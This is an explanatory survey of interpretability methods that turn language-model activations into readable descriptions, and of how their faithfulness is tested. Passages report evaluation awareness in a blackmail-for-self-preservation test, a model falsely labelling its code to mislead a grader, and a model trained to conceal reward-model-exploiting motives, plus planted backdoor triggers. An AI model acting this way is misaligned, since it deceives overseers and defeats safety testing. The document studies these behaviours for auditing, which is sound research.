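The verbaliser, the model that writes the description, has the same architecture as the subject model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for four or five snippets of text describing a vector. The activation, rescaled to a fixed length, replaces the initial vector of a placeholder token in the prompt. In the versions for open models, this length is much greater than that of an ordinary token's vector. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspect that a long vector passes through the early layers almost unchanged and so reaches the layers that can interpret it.

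The second model, the reconstructor, is a copy of the subject model up to the layer being read. It processes the description inside another fixed prompt, and its residual stream at the last token provides a vector from that layer. Because this vector reflects the description rather than the text the subject model was processing, a learned matrix and offset convert it into an estimate of the original activation.

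Write $V$ for the verbaliser, $R$ for the reconstructor, $z$ for a description and $h$ for an activation scaled to length one. The reconstruction error and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) are

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\, \mathbb{E}_{z \sim V(\cdot \mid h)} \lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2, \qquad \text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_{h} \lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert_2^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. An FVE of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and an FVE of 1 is a perfect reconstruction.

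The denominator corrects for the component that all activations share, as the centred score did for MAEM. If the average activation has length 0.7, the denominator is $1 - 0.7^2 = 0.51$. If the reconstructions also have length one and a raw cosine similarity of 0.9 with the originals, the average error is $2(1 - 0.9) = 0.2$ and the FVE is 0.61. Raising the similarity to 0.95 raises the FVE to 0.80.

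### Training the two models together

A verbaliser that starts as an untrained copy of the subject model produces nonsense, because it has never been given a deep-layer activation in place of a token's vector. Training therefore begins with a warm start. The researchers cut passages of text at random points, recorded the activation at the last token of each, and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarise the text up to that point. They then trained the verbaliser to produce the summary from the activation and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the summary.

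The prompt for these summaries told Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model must be "thinking about" to predict the next words. For a passage on Korean history that breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", Opus 4.5 wrote that the name "Joseon" needs completing and that an account of a cabinet meeting should follow. Opus 4.5 saw the text but not the activation, so the verbaliser is first trained on Opus 4.5's guesses about what the activation encodes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that this introduces unknown biases. The style of the summaries, short paragraphs with topic headings, persists through the rest of training.

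The second stage needs no summaries. Each step takes a batch of activations, samples descriptions from the verbaliser and updates both models at once:

- The reconstructor takes an ordinary regression step that moves $R(z)$ towards $h$.
- The verbaliser takes a reinforcement learning step that makes descriptions with low reconstruction error more likely. For the open models, training compares several descriptions of the same activation, much as MAEM's training compares eight texts.

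The verbaliser's reward treats the reconstructor as fixed within each step. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the method, gives the reward as the negative logarithm of the squared error, together with a penalty:

$$r(h, z) = -\log \lVert h - R(z) \rVert_2^2 - \beta K$$

Here $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, and $K$ is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution differs from another. According to *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026), $K$ compares the verbaliser's next-token probabilities with those it had after the warm start. The penalty discourages the verbaliser from drifting from fluent English, even where stranger text would lower the error.

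The logarithm is left over from an earlier design, in which a few unusually long activations caused very large errors. Scaling every activation to length one has since solved that problem. In informal tests, removing the logarithm slowed training but gave much better writing at the same FVE.

### Reconstruction and informativeness

The warm start typically gives an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the FVE grows roughly in line with the logarithm of the number of training steps $n$:

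$$\text{FVE}(n) \approx a + b \log n$$

In this pattern, each doubling of the training steps adds about the same amount to the FVE, so going from 1,000 to 2,000 steps helps about as much as going from 100 to 200. The pattern can't continue indefinitely because the FVE can't exceed 1.

It also doesn't show how the method scales with model size, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed how many parameters these models have and each NLA had its own training budget. Results from open models are also inconclusive. The FVE for Gemma-3-27B rose from 0.38 to 0.71, while kitft's model card for *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av* gives 0.752 for the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B. The Qwen figure comes from the same mix of chat and web text that the NLA trained on, and the two runs may differ in other ways.

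A higher FVE shows that the reconstructor can make better use of the descriptions, but it doesn't show that a person can. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore ran five tests where they could predict some of what an activation should encode, and checked whether the descriptions contained it. Scores improved during training for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. For example, the Opus 4.6 NLA's score on a classification test rose only from 83% to 86%.

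Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout, yet its NLA did best on four of the five tests. FVE is therefore a poor way to rank NLAs for different subject models, though it is useful for tracking progress within one training run. The tests also don't show that anyone needs an NLA for these tasks, since a language model given the full input would probably score well on all of them.

### Changing a planned rhyme

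Researchers can test a description by editing it and checking whether the subject model's behaviour changes accordingly. One experiment used the opening line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Opus 4.6 normally follows with a line ending in "rabbit". At the line break, before the model had written the second line, the description mentioned a rabbit as the likely ending.

The researchers changed every rabbit-related word in the description to a mouse-related one, so that "rabbit" became "mouse", "habit" became "house" and "carrots" became "cheese". They ran the original description $z$ and the edited description $z'$ through the reconstructor and took the difference. They then added that difference to the subject model's activation at the line break:

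$$\Delta = R(z') - R(z), \qquad h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the change. Using the difference, rather than inserting $R(z')$ directly, cancels errors that both reconstructions share.

At a strength of 0.5 or more, "rabbit" disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report an overall success rate of roughly half, and some of the successes were clumsy, such as a line ending with "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the whole activation with the edited reconstruction didn't change the rhyme in Opus 4.6, but it consistently did in Haiku 3.5, with an NLA trained at the layer where earlier research had located the planning. The difficulty with Opus 4.6 may therefore be partly that the NLA reads the wrong layer for this behaviour.

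The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might have made that word more likely without altering any plan. A second experiment avoided this problem. A system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even one, without mentioning the reward. The researchers edited descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty, then steered a single token of the prompt in the resulting direction. This increased odd answers more than steering in a random direction did, although the edit contained no request for odd numbers.

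Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this as evidence that the descriptions capture what the model believes about the reward. Šekrst and Geld prefer a weaker reading, in which the added vector may work like a new prompt stating that even numbers bring a penalty. The experiment would then show that the resulting state affects the choice, but not that it is a belief. The behaviour is also fragile, since it depends on the size of the reward in the formula and doesn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

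### Tracing odd behaviour to its cause

NLAs have been most useful for suggesting explanations that nobody had thought to test. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one transcript, the NLA descriptions referred to Russian well before the model switched to it, and even before the user mentioned vodka, the only obvious cue. When the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne", the model still replied in Russian.

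They then searched for language names in the descriptions from five such transcripts, each involving a different language. Mentions of the language the model eventually used appeared early and often, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero, so momentary confusion was an unlikely explanation. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply in the original language, and later found such examples.

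The faulty data is good evidence because it exists independently of the NLA. It doesn't confirm every description, and the idea of translated prompts came from the researchers rather than the NLA. But a method that answers specific questions would have been little help until someone suspected that the model was treating the user as Russian.

In another case, Opus 4.6 reported the correct answer to a sum even though a rigged tool had returned a wrong one. The descriptions suggested that the model had computed the answer earlier. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much particular SAE features contribute to an output, supported this explanation.

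### Measuring awareness of being tested

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. If a model recognizes that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness, the results are harder to trust, and its written reasoning doesn't always reveal this awareness. In one test, Opus 4.6 learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In a transcript where it didn't blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

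To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated a description for each. A language model judged whether any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. Its judgments matched those of two of the researchers on 97% of 186 descriptions they had graded by hand.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which announced the method, reports that the descriptions indicated awareness of being tested on 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive actions during coding. The rate was below 1% for claude.ai conversations from users who had agreed to share their data. It was above 5% on ten of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model had never mentioned being tested.

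One suspicious description is enough to flag a transcript, so these percentages say little about how common such descriptions are. If each description independently has a probability $p$ of mentioning a test, the probability of flagging the transcript is

$$P(\text{flagged}) = 1 - (1 - p)^{50}$$

A rate of 26% would then require only about 0.6% of descriptions to mention a test. Real mentions probably cluster in certain transcripts, so the true share could be higher. The measure can also flag a transcript because of its topic alone. It flagged two of 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, both of them conversations about designing evaluations.

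Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether the measure changed in the expected direction, because there is no independent record of the model's actual beliefs to check these figures against. The measure was higher on tests than in ordinary use. It rose when they added a vector associated with being tested to the model's activations, and fell when they subtracted it. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic, it fell or stayed the same, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

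The steering result shows that the verbaliser can detect this content when someone has put it there, but it doesn't show that the unsteered model had it. Šekrst and Geld point out that a state representing an artificial prompt or a benchmark's formatting would pass the same checks. The comparisons are better evidence that the activations differ between tests and ordinary use than that the model believes it is being tested.

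The measure can also miss awareness. On the blackmail test, it was lower than the rate at which the model openly mentioned being tested. The model's responses ran to thousands of tokens, so a random sample of 50 could easily miss the relevant passage, and even the descriptions for tokens next to an open mention often showed no sign of awareness.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues planned to include these checks in later pre-release audits. An audit of Claude Mythos Preview had already used NLAs, whose descriptions suggested that the model had added a label to its code falsely stating that it had used no macros, in order to mislead its grader.

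Whether later audits used NLAs is less clear. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 (June 2026) reports significant rates of evaluation awareness that the models don't always put into words. The *System Card* for Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 (September 2026) also lists an analysis of the models' internals. NLAs don't appear by name in the summary or table of contents of either card.

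### Finding a hidden motive

The most demanding test of NLAs was an auditing game, in which an AI agent investigates a model that researchers have given a hidden motive. The model was a version of Haiku 3.5 whose training data included synthetic documents about an invented Oxford study. The study listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by reward models, the systems that score a language model's answers during training. Researchers then trained Haiku to act on 47 of these preferences, such as adding chocolate to recipes, and to conceal why.

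The auditor, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to find the single cause behind the odd behaviours. It could talk to the subject and, depending on the condition, also read NLA descriptions, inspect SAE features or search the training data. It succeeded if its report established that the subject knew its behaviours exploited documented flaws in reward models. Claude Opus 4.6 graded the reports.

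Without access to the training data, auditors with an NLA won between 12% and 15% of the time, according to Anthropic. Auditors without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the subject to add chocolate to a recipe, then found descriptions that labelled the behaviour a known reward-model bias. NLAs helped auditors connect odd behaviours to a common cause, but didn't significantly increase the number of odd behaviours they found.

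Even with an NLA and a setting that was favourable in some ways, the auditor failed in at least 85% of attempts. The NLA's training text contained none of the synthetic documents, but both of its halves started as copies of the altered Haiku, which had been trained on them. This setup is fair, since researchers would do the same in a real audit, but it leaves open how much of the verbaliser's description came from the activation and how much from its own weights.

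The choice of layer also mattered. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had found a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model, the depth used for the five tests of informativeness, described individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know in advance which layer to read.

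Searching the training data can work better when the auditor knows where to look. When agents had access only to the early training data, which contained the synthetic documents, they often found those documents almost immediately by searching for "reward model". The NLA did not help in that condition.

### What the reconstruction score leaves unchecked

Running one of MAEM's samples through the subject model checks it, but this doesn't work for an NLA description, because a description of a text needn't put the model in the same state as the text itself. The reconstructor provides the check instead, but it was trained alongside the verbaliser, so the two can lower the error with any code that works for both. In early experiments without a warm start, some runs produced garbled text even as the FVE rose. Copying the source text would also lower the error, and descriptions do sometimes quote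 it. They can't copy all of it, because they have fewer than 500 tokens and the training activations come from longer texts.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for a hidden code by altering descriptions without changing their meaning. Paraphrasing them, shuffling their points or translating them into French reduced FVE only slightly, and the drops didn't grow during training. Most of the useful information therefore seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words. The writing still got steadily worse, so the KL penalty slowed the drift away from good English but didn't stop it.

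A readable description can still be wrong. For example, a verbaliser might name King Jungjong whenever a passage is about Korea's Joseon dynasty, whether or not the passage mentions him. The reconstructor could learn that "Jungjong" stands for the dynasty, and the false detail would then improve the reconstruction. Translating the description into French wouldn't reveal the problem, because the translation would keep the king's name. Real NLA descriptions contain false details of this kind.

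Šekrst and Geld distinguish identifying an activation from explaining it. A good reconstruction shows that a description contains enough information to pick out the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested this distinction on one publicly released NLA. The reconstructor converted competing descriptions into vectors, and the description whose vector was closest to the real activation won. The correct description won all 320 comparisons against descriptions of activations from other conversations. When each rival was the correct description with one claim made false, the correct one won only 60.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 percentage points, that difference could be due to chance.

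A private code doesn't explain the failure. When another model reworded the descriptions without changing their meaning, reconstruction worsened by only 2.1% of the distance to a description of a different activation. A human reader would probably do worse than the reconstructor at spotting false claims, since the test compared each vector with the real activation, which a reader can't do. The experiment assumes that the NLA's original description is true. If that description contained false details, some answers counted as right were partly wrong, and the 60.2% may understate how well the reconstructor separates true from false.

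### Asking about an activation directly

An activation oracle answers questions about an activation instead of describing it freely. The idea is older than NLAs, but earlier versions handled only narrow sets of questions. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained general-purpose oracles on Claude Haiku 3.5 and three open models, the largest of which was Llama-3.3-70B. The oracle adds each activation to a placeholder after its second layer, with the formula that MAEM later used, and then answers a question such as "Is this sentiment positive?"

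About one million training examples came from three kinds of task. In the first, the oracle received activations from a conversation governed by hidden instructions and answered questions about those instructions. The second used yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets. In the third, context prediction, the oracle received activations from 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and had to write up to 20 of the tokens that came before or after them. Context prediction needs no labels, so any text can supply examples, and the half that asks for earlier tokens closely resembles activation inversion.

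Karvonen and colleagues then tested the oracles on models with secrets that never appeared in the input. One group of models had learned to give hints about a secret word without revealing it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On models that followed hidden instructions in an encoded prompt, the oracle scored 59% and the best earlier method scored 52%.

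Variety in the training data helped. As the researchers added tasks one after another, ten of the twelve combinations of model and test scored best with the full mixture. This supports training on context prediction alongside questions, but this result alone doesn't separate the effect of context prediction from that of the other tasks.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues compared two ways of preparing Opus 4.6 to become an oracle: NLA training and training to copy the text before an activation. Both usually helped, and copying was often competitive while being simpler and taking less compute. Longer NLA training didn't reliably produce better oracles, and sometimes the warm start alone was better. After too much copying (two or three million sequences), the oracle ignored the question in one test and tried to reproduce the preceding text.

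Chalnev independently developed cycle-consistent activation oracles, which combine an oracle with the round trip that NLAs use. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe the method as closely related to theirs, with a verbaliser and reconstructor, a supervised warm start, and reinforcement learning under a KL penalty. Chalnev's version reads the middle layer of Qwen3-8B, and its warm start uses question answering and token prediction instead of summaries written by Claude. Its outputs are mostly guesses about the surrounding text, whereas Anthropic's NLAs keep the summary style of their warm start. This difference suggests that much of what makes the NLAs' output look like a description comes from the warm start.

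A researcher can ask an oracle about exactly the property of interest, but the question itself can influence the answer. Simple wording changes shifted the scores of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' oracles by about 10% in either direction. An oracle asked whether the model treats a user as Russian can also give a plausible answer without using the activation. The NLA's prompt contains no such hint, so a mention of Russian in its output is stronger evidence that the activation encodes that information.

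## Telling decoded content from the decoder's own guesses

A decoder built from a capable language model can add plausible details to almost any description, whether or not the activation encodes them. If an activation encodes only "a clinical note about an older woman", the decoder can still supply a name, an age and a prescription. The result reads as well as an accurate description, so fluency is no evidence that the details came from the activation.

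A decoder can mislead its reader in three ways:

- **Addition.** The decoder states something that the activation doesn't encode. If the claim is also false of the subject model's input or state, it is a confabulation.
- **Text inversion.** The decoder recovers the input text and then works out the answer itself. The answer may be correct, but a reader could have got it from the prompt.
- **Omission.** The activation encodes something, and the decoder leaves it out.

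Decoded content can be hard to tell apart from the decoder's own guesses. One test passage for MAEM begins "The letters stopped coming after the telegram" and later mentions a ration book, but it never mentions a war. MAEM's sample for this passage contains the word "war". The subject model may have represented that idea, or the decoder may have recovered the telegram and the ration book and inferred the war from them.

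### Answering from the text alone

Li and colleagues call information privileged if someone can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. To find out whether existing tests require privileged information, they asked their six kinds of factual question with and without activations. Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B each served as both subject model and decoder.

Latent interpretation tuning (LIT) trains the decoder to answer questions from the activations of every token in a text. It answered 64% of questions correctly on average with Llama, and an ordinary copy of Llama given only the text and the question also got 64%. With Ministral, LIT scored 61% and the text-only model 68%. Patchscopes, which needs no training, scored 38% with Llama and 27% with Ministral. The scoring may understate the text-only results, because an answer counted only if it appeared within the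 first 20 tokens, and untrained models tend to give wordier replies.

Equal scores don't show that LIT works by recovering the text, so Li and colleagues tested whether the activations contain enough of the text to make recovery possible. They trained Llama on 8.8 million passages to reconstruct a text from Llama's layer-15 activations, and trained Ministral to do the same with its own. As in their comparison of T5-Base with Llama, a second model then answered the questions from the reconstruction alone.

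With activations from every token, answers based on Llama's reconstructions were right 64% of the time, the same as LIT. With a single activation, answers based on T5-Base's reconstructions were right 31% of the time, compared with 10% for Patchscopes from the same layer. Patchscopes scored 38% on a more generous test, which inserted the activation at each decoder layer and counted a question as correct if any output contained the answer.

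When both methods read only layer 15, LIT scored 68% on athletes' positions and 83% on their sports, while the best results from reconstructed text were 58% and 76%. These figures, from the paper itself, contradict its claim that inversion always does better in this comparison.

A decoder can therefore pass these benchmarks without reading any of the subject model's knowledge. This doesn't mean activations contain nothing beyond the input. If the input text is enough to answer every question, a decoder that reads the subject model's knowledge will get the same score as one that reconstructs the prompt.

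### Facts that only the subject model knows

To separate the subject model's knowledge from the decoder's, Li and colleagues created PersonaQA, a set of invented people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. They trained the subject model, but not the decoder, on biographies of these people and interviews with them. The decoder should therefore be able to answer correctly only by reading the activations.

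The dataset has three versions. In the original, a person's attributes fit the associations of their name, so someone with a typically Italian name is more likely to come from Italy. The shuffled version breaks those associations by swapping attributes between people. In the fantasy version, both the people and their attributes are invented. The table gives Llama's average accuracy over the six attributes.

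| Method | Original | Shuffled | Fantasy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 15% | 1% | 0% |
| Patchscopes | 23% | 12% | 0% |
| LIT | 33% | 4% | 0% |

Almost all of LIT's lead on the original version disappears when names no longer predict attributes, which suggests that little of the lead came from access to the subject model's knowledge. Even when the activations came from a subject model trained on the shuffled facts, the decoder's answers matched the original, stereotyped attributes better than the shuffled ones. Patchscopes does better than LIT on the shuffled version mainly because of sports and board games. Few sports and board games are common, so a method that gets many attempts can guess the right one by chance.

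The zeros on the fantasy version are harder to interpret. Li and colleagues confirmed that the subject model had learnt the facts, but a fact stored in its weights needn't appear in the activations the decoder read from the first 15 layers. The decoder would also have had to write invented words it had never seen. A score of zero could therefore reflect missing information, an omission by the decoder, or both.

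Li and colleagues next trained the decoder on the fantasy facts too, using a larger set of people with at most ten possible values per attribute. LIT's accuracy rose to 24% and Patchscopes' to 35%. A linear probe, which has no world knowledge, reached 25%. They then fed activations from an ordinary Llama that had never learnt the facts into the same kind of decoder, and LIT scored 27% and Patchscopes 37%.

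The decoders did at least as well in that last test, where the subject model lacked the facts, as they did when it had them, so their scores are no evidence that they decoded the facts from the model. Li and colleagues say a faithful decoder should have scored zero in that test, but this is too strict, because a guess among ten equally common values is right 10% of the time, and Patchscopes gets several guesses. All of these experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues leave open whether larger decoders would be more or less faithful.

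### Which claims in a description to trust

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked NLA descriptions claim by claim, because the descriptions aren't answers to questions. They ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary documents and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to extract the claims about the input text, rate how specific each was and judge whether the text supported it. Haiku made some mistakes, but the researchers considered it generally reliable.

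Claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names, quotations and other details. Most of the false claims were related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the NLA named a particular set of royal annals that the passage didn't mention. False claims were common throughout training, and their rate stayed roughly flat while the reconstructions improved. This makes it less likely that the reinforcement learning stage causes them, but more of the same training is also unlikely to remove them.

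The researchers generated descriptions for the last ten tokens of each text and counted how many of the earlier descriptions repeated a claim from the final one. Claims that recurred were more likely to be true. A theme usually persists from one token to the next, while an invented detail may change each time. Repetition doesn't prove a claim is true, though, because a habitual mistake, like the one about King Jungjong, would also recur.

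The reconstructor is less helpful for identifying the decoder's guesses. On average, deleting a true claim from a description increased the reconstruction error more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false but related claim increased it more than deleting an unrelated one. These differences were too noisy to judge individual claims. Rewriting descriptions to remove contradictions also made reconstruction much worse, so contradictory claims may still contain information that the reconstructor uses.

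Fraser-Taliente and colleagues look for recurring themes and note where they appear. In the rigged-tool case, the descriptions referred to deception only at the token where Opus 4.6 gave an answer that differed from the tool's. The researchers therefore concluded that the model had registered the mismatch, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

All of this evidence concerns claims about the input text, which anyone can check by reading the text. Claims about what the subject model believes or intends can't be checked this way, and they may be more or less accurate than claims about the text.

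Activation oracles confabulate too. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues asked one of their oracles to explain a model's answer to a request about bypassing electronic locks, and the oracle confidently gave an unrelated reason about memorable brand names.

### Questions that the text can't answer

One way to discourage text inversion is to train the decoder on questions that the text alone doesn't settle. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) took passages of a model's own step-by-step reasoning and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each in two. Sonnet then wrote a question about the second part that would be hard to answer from the first part's text but plausibly answerable from its activations. The decoder received only the first part's activations.

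The questions in LatentQA, the older set, are about details of a complicated prompt. Bauer and colleagues argue that activations often don't contain these details, in which case the training rewards guessing. Replacing LatentQA with the new questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark, AObench, from 0.244 to 0.310, where zero is chance. Further changes, including reading five neighbouring layers and inserting the activations more strongly, raised it to 0.435.

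The answers also became more specific. A chance-adjusted score for avoiding vagueness rose from 0.076 to 0.205. Bauer and colleagues report less hallucination as well, but their numbers are hard to use. They present a rise in the hallucination score from 68.8% to 84.6% as an improvement, yet they attribute one of the intermediate rises to the oracle making more claims that could be false. They acknowledge that the improved oracles still hallucinate frequently.

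One result suggests that activations can add information beyond the text. When asked to explain why Qwen3-8B was about to backtrack in its reasoning, the original oracle scored 1.26 out of 5 with the last token's activation and 2.10 with the activations of the last 50 tokens. Qwen3-8B itself scored lower than 2.10 when given the full text and the same question. But only the oracle had been trained on answering questions. A fairer comparison would give both models the same training, as Li and colleagues did when they trained a version of Llama on LatentQA with text in place of activations.

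Bauer and colleagues also found a simple filter for false answers. When asked to name a subject model's secret word, the oracle was right 46.6% of the time. They drew ten answers for each case and kept the case only if at least 80% of the answers agreed. This left 19.4% of the cases, and the oracle was right on 94.3% of those. The filter removes most false answers, but it also removes more than half of the correct ones.

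Different decoders can make the same mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. In a test by Zhao and colleagues, the source text was about a patient called Mrs Wicks. Four decoders trained in different ways all named her "GD", "Mrs. GD" or "Mrs. G". Zhao and colleagues suggest that something in the activation prompts this name. All four decoders were also built on Llama-3.1-8B and trained on the same texts, so they may share a tendency to make this error.

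### When the decoder leaves something out

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes whether a concept is present in the activation from whether the oracle can turn it into the intended answer, an ability the paper calls "AO-verbalizability". A wrong or missing answer can reflect either, so an oracle's failure to mention a concept is poor evidence that the subject model doesn't represent it.

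Bauer and colleagues found that oracles based on Qwen models tend to answer "No" to yes-or-no questions, whatever the activation. On a test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the original oracle's accuracy was 50%, the same as guessing. But ranking cases by the gap between its scores for "Yes" and "No" put a sycophantic case above a non-sycophantic one 83% of the time, so the oracle had picked up information that its written answers didn't show.

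Some information may be harder to recover. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular trigger sets off. Such a model may be unable to describe its trigger even when other interpretability methods can detect it. They don't know whether an NLA, which starts as a copy of the model, would have the same difficulty.

### Rewarding accurate reconstructions

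Zhao and colleagues designed their preference training to reduce false details. A separate model answers questions from the decoder's reconstruction, so a reader can check whether a wrong answer came from the reconstruction or from the answering model.

For each activation, the decoder writes eight reconstructions, and each receives a reward:

$$R = 0.35\,G + 0.35\,D + 0.30\,A, \qquad A = \frac{2\,|S \cap T|}{|S| + |T|}$$

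$G$ and $D$ are the grades for answers about the gist and about a detail. $A$ compares the names and numbers in the source, $S$, with those in the reconstruction, $T$. The reconstruction with the highest reward becomes the preferred output $z^+$, unless it is highly repetitive, in which case the next best is used. The one with the lowest reward becomes the rejected output $z^-$. Zhao and colleagues discard the pair if the rewards differ by 0.2 or less, or if the preferred output has the lower $A$.

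Training then uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

$$L = -\log \sigma\!\left(0.1\left[\log\frac{\pi(z^+ \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^+ \mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi(z^- \mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(z^- \mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $h$ is the activation, $\pi$ is the probability under the decoder being trained, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the probability under a frozen copy from the start of the round, and $\sigma$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred output gains probability relative to the rejected one. In a smaller experiment, training on the preferred outputs alone raised the gist score from 0.254 to 0.257, while DPO, which also uses the rejected outputs, raised it to 0.334 with the same reward.

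The table shows the results for a Qwen3-4B decoder reading Llama-3.1-8B's activations. An output counts as repetitive if at least half of its four-word sequences are repeats.

| Training | Gist | Detail | Repetitive outputs | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction only | 0.346 | 0.433 | 1.5% | 96.5% |
| One round of DPO | 0.443 | 0.501 | 10.8% | 95.0% |
| Four rounds of DPO | 0.625 | 0.623 | 36.6% | 88.9% |

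The best competing method scored 0.454 on gist and 0.531 on detail. Repetition grew with each round even though repetitive texts could never be the preferred output in a pair. Different inputs still almost never produced identical outputs, so the decoder wasn't producing the same stock text regardless of the activation.

The reward only mildly discourages false details. The grader gives zero for both a wrong name and a missing one, so $G$ and $D$ don't penalise guessing. Only $A$ does. Suppose the source contains three names and the reconstruction has one of them, so $A$ is 0.5. Adding a second name raises $A$ to 0.8 if it is right and lowers it to 0.4 if it is wrong, so a guess raises $A$ on average if it has more than a 25% chance of being right.

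Zhao and colleagues also tested the decoders on 250 one-sentence clinical summaries, a kind of text outside the training data. Llama decoded its own activations.

| Method | Name correct | Name invented | Age within two years | Sex correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three decoders trained on questions | 1–9% | 87–99% | 32–39% | 99–100% |
| Reconstruction only | 0% | 6% | 49% | 96% |
| Four rounds of DPO | 3% | 10% | 27% | 70% |
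| Answering with no context | 0% | 0% | 20% | 70% |

The reconstructing decoders invented far fewer names than the decoders trained on questions, probably because of their two-step design. Their second model can report that the text mentions no name, while the decoders trained on questions had learnt to answer whatever they were asked. Preference training (DPO) wasn't the reason, since the rate of invented names was already 6% before it and rose to 10% afterwards.

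DPO improved the broader content. The score for the patient's main complaint rose from 0.38 to 0.51, and on a separate set of harmful requests the score for the user's intent rose from 0.64 to 0.77. But accuracy on the patient's sex fell to the level of a model given no information about the patient.

The method is also faithful only in a limited sense, because its reward compares the output with the source text. The decoder gets the same reward for correctly guessing a detail of the text as for reading it from the activation. It gets no reward for a true statement about the subject model's state unless the statement also helps someone answer questions about the text.

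### Controls and the errors they detect

No single test catches additions, text inversion and omissions, so researchers need several controls.

| Control | What it can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mismatched activations: swap in an activation from another input, or score the output against another target | Stock answers that would fit any activation | The decoder may have recovered only the input text |
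| Untrained decoder: insert the same activation into the original model | A score that comes from a lenient judge or from the original model's abilities | Training may have taught the decoder to guess better |
| Text-only baseline: give a similar model the input and no activation | Mistaking a test of the input for a test of the subject model's knowledge | The activation may still contain more than the test asks about |
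| Planted facts: teach the subject model something the decoder can't know | Correct answers from the decoder's own knowledge | A failure may be an omission, or the fact may be absent from the activation |
| Forward pass: run a sample through the subject model | Samples that don't reproduce the activation | Which properties of the sample produced the match |

*Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* used the first two controls in its test of steering vectors. On the text concepts, eight MAEM samples scored 95.8%, an untrained copy of the subject model scored 19.5%, and samples written for a different concept scored 0%. The judge's choices therefore depended on the samples, which in turn depended on the vector.

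Judges need a similar control, because a language model asked whether a text mentions a concept may say yes too often. For passages with an unstated theme, such as the one about the telegram, De Schamphelaere and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5 whether any of eight samples named the theme. They then repeated the question with another passage's theme and subtracted that rate from the first. After subtraction, MAEM scored 31.4% and the NLA 38.2%. This corrects for a judge that says yes too often, but not for a decoder that reconstructs the passage and infers the theme from it.

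Their strongest control used planted facts. They trained 48 small adapters, each of which makes the subject model produce a list of related words, the payload, after a trigger. In one, the code 864 leads to "briar rose, sleeping beauty, enchanted kingdom". Each adapter changes a weight matrix by the product of two vectors. For an input $h$, it adds

$$\Delta W h = b\,(a \cdot h)$$

The read vector $a$ detects the trigger, and the write vector $b$ determines what the adapter adds in response. MAEM had no prior information about which payload belonged to which adapter.

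For the 32 adapters with an everyday word as a trigger, 85% of MAEM's samples for the write vector contained a word from the payload. The rate was at most 2% when the samples were scored against another adapter's payload. MAEM did worse on the 16 adapters triggered by a three-digit code, where only 21% of samples mentioned the payload and none of the samples for the read vector mentioned the code. The researchers tried each vector and its opposite and reported whichever did better. This favours the method but can't explain a gap as large as 85% to 2%.

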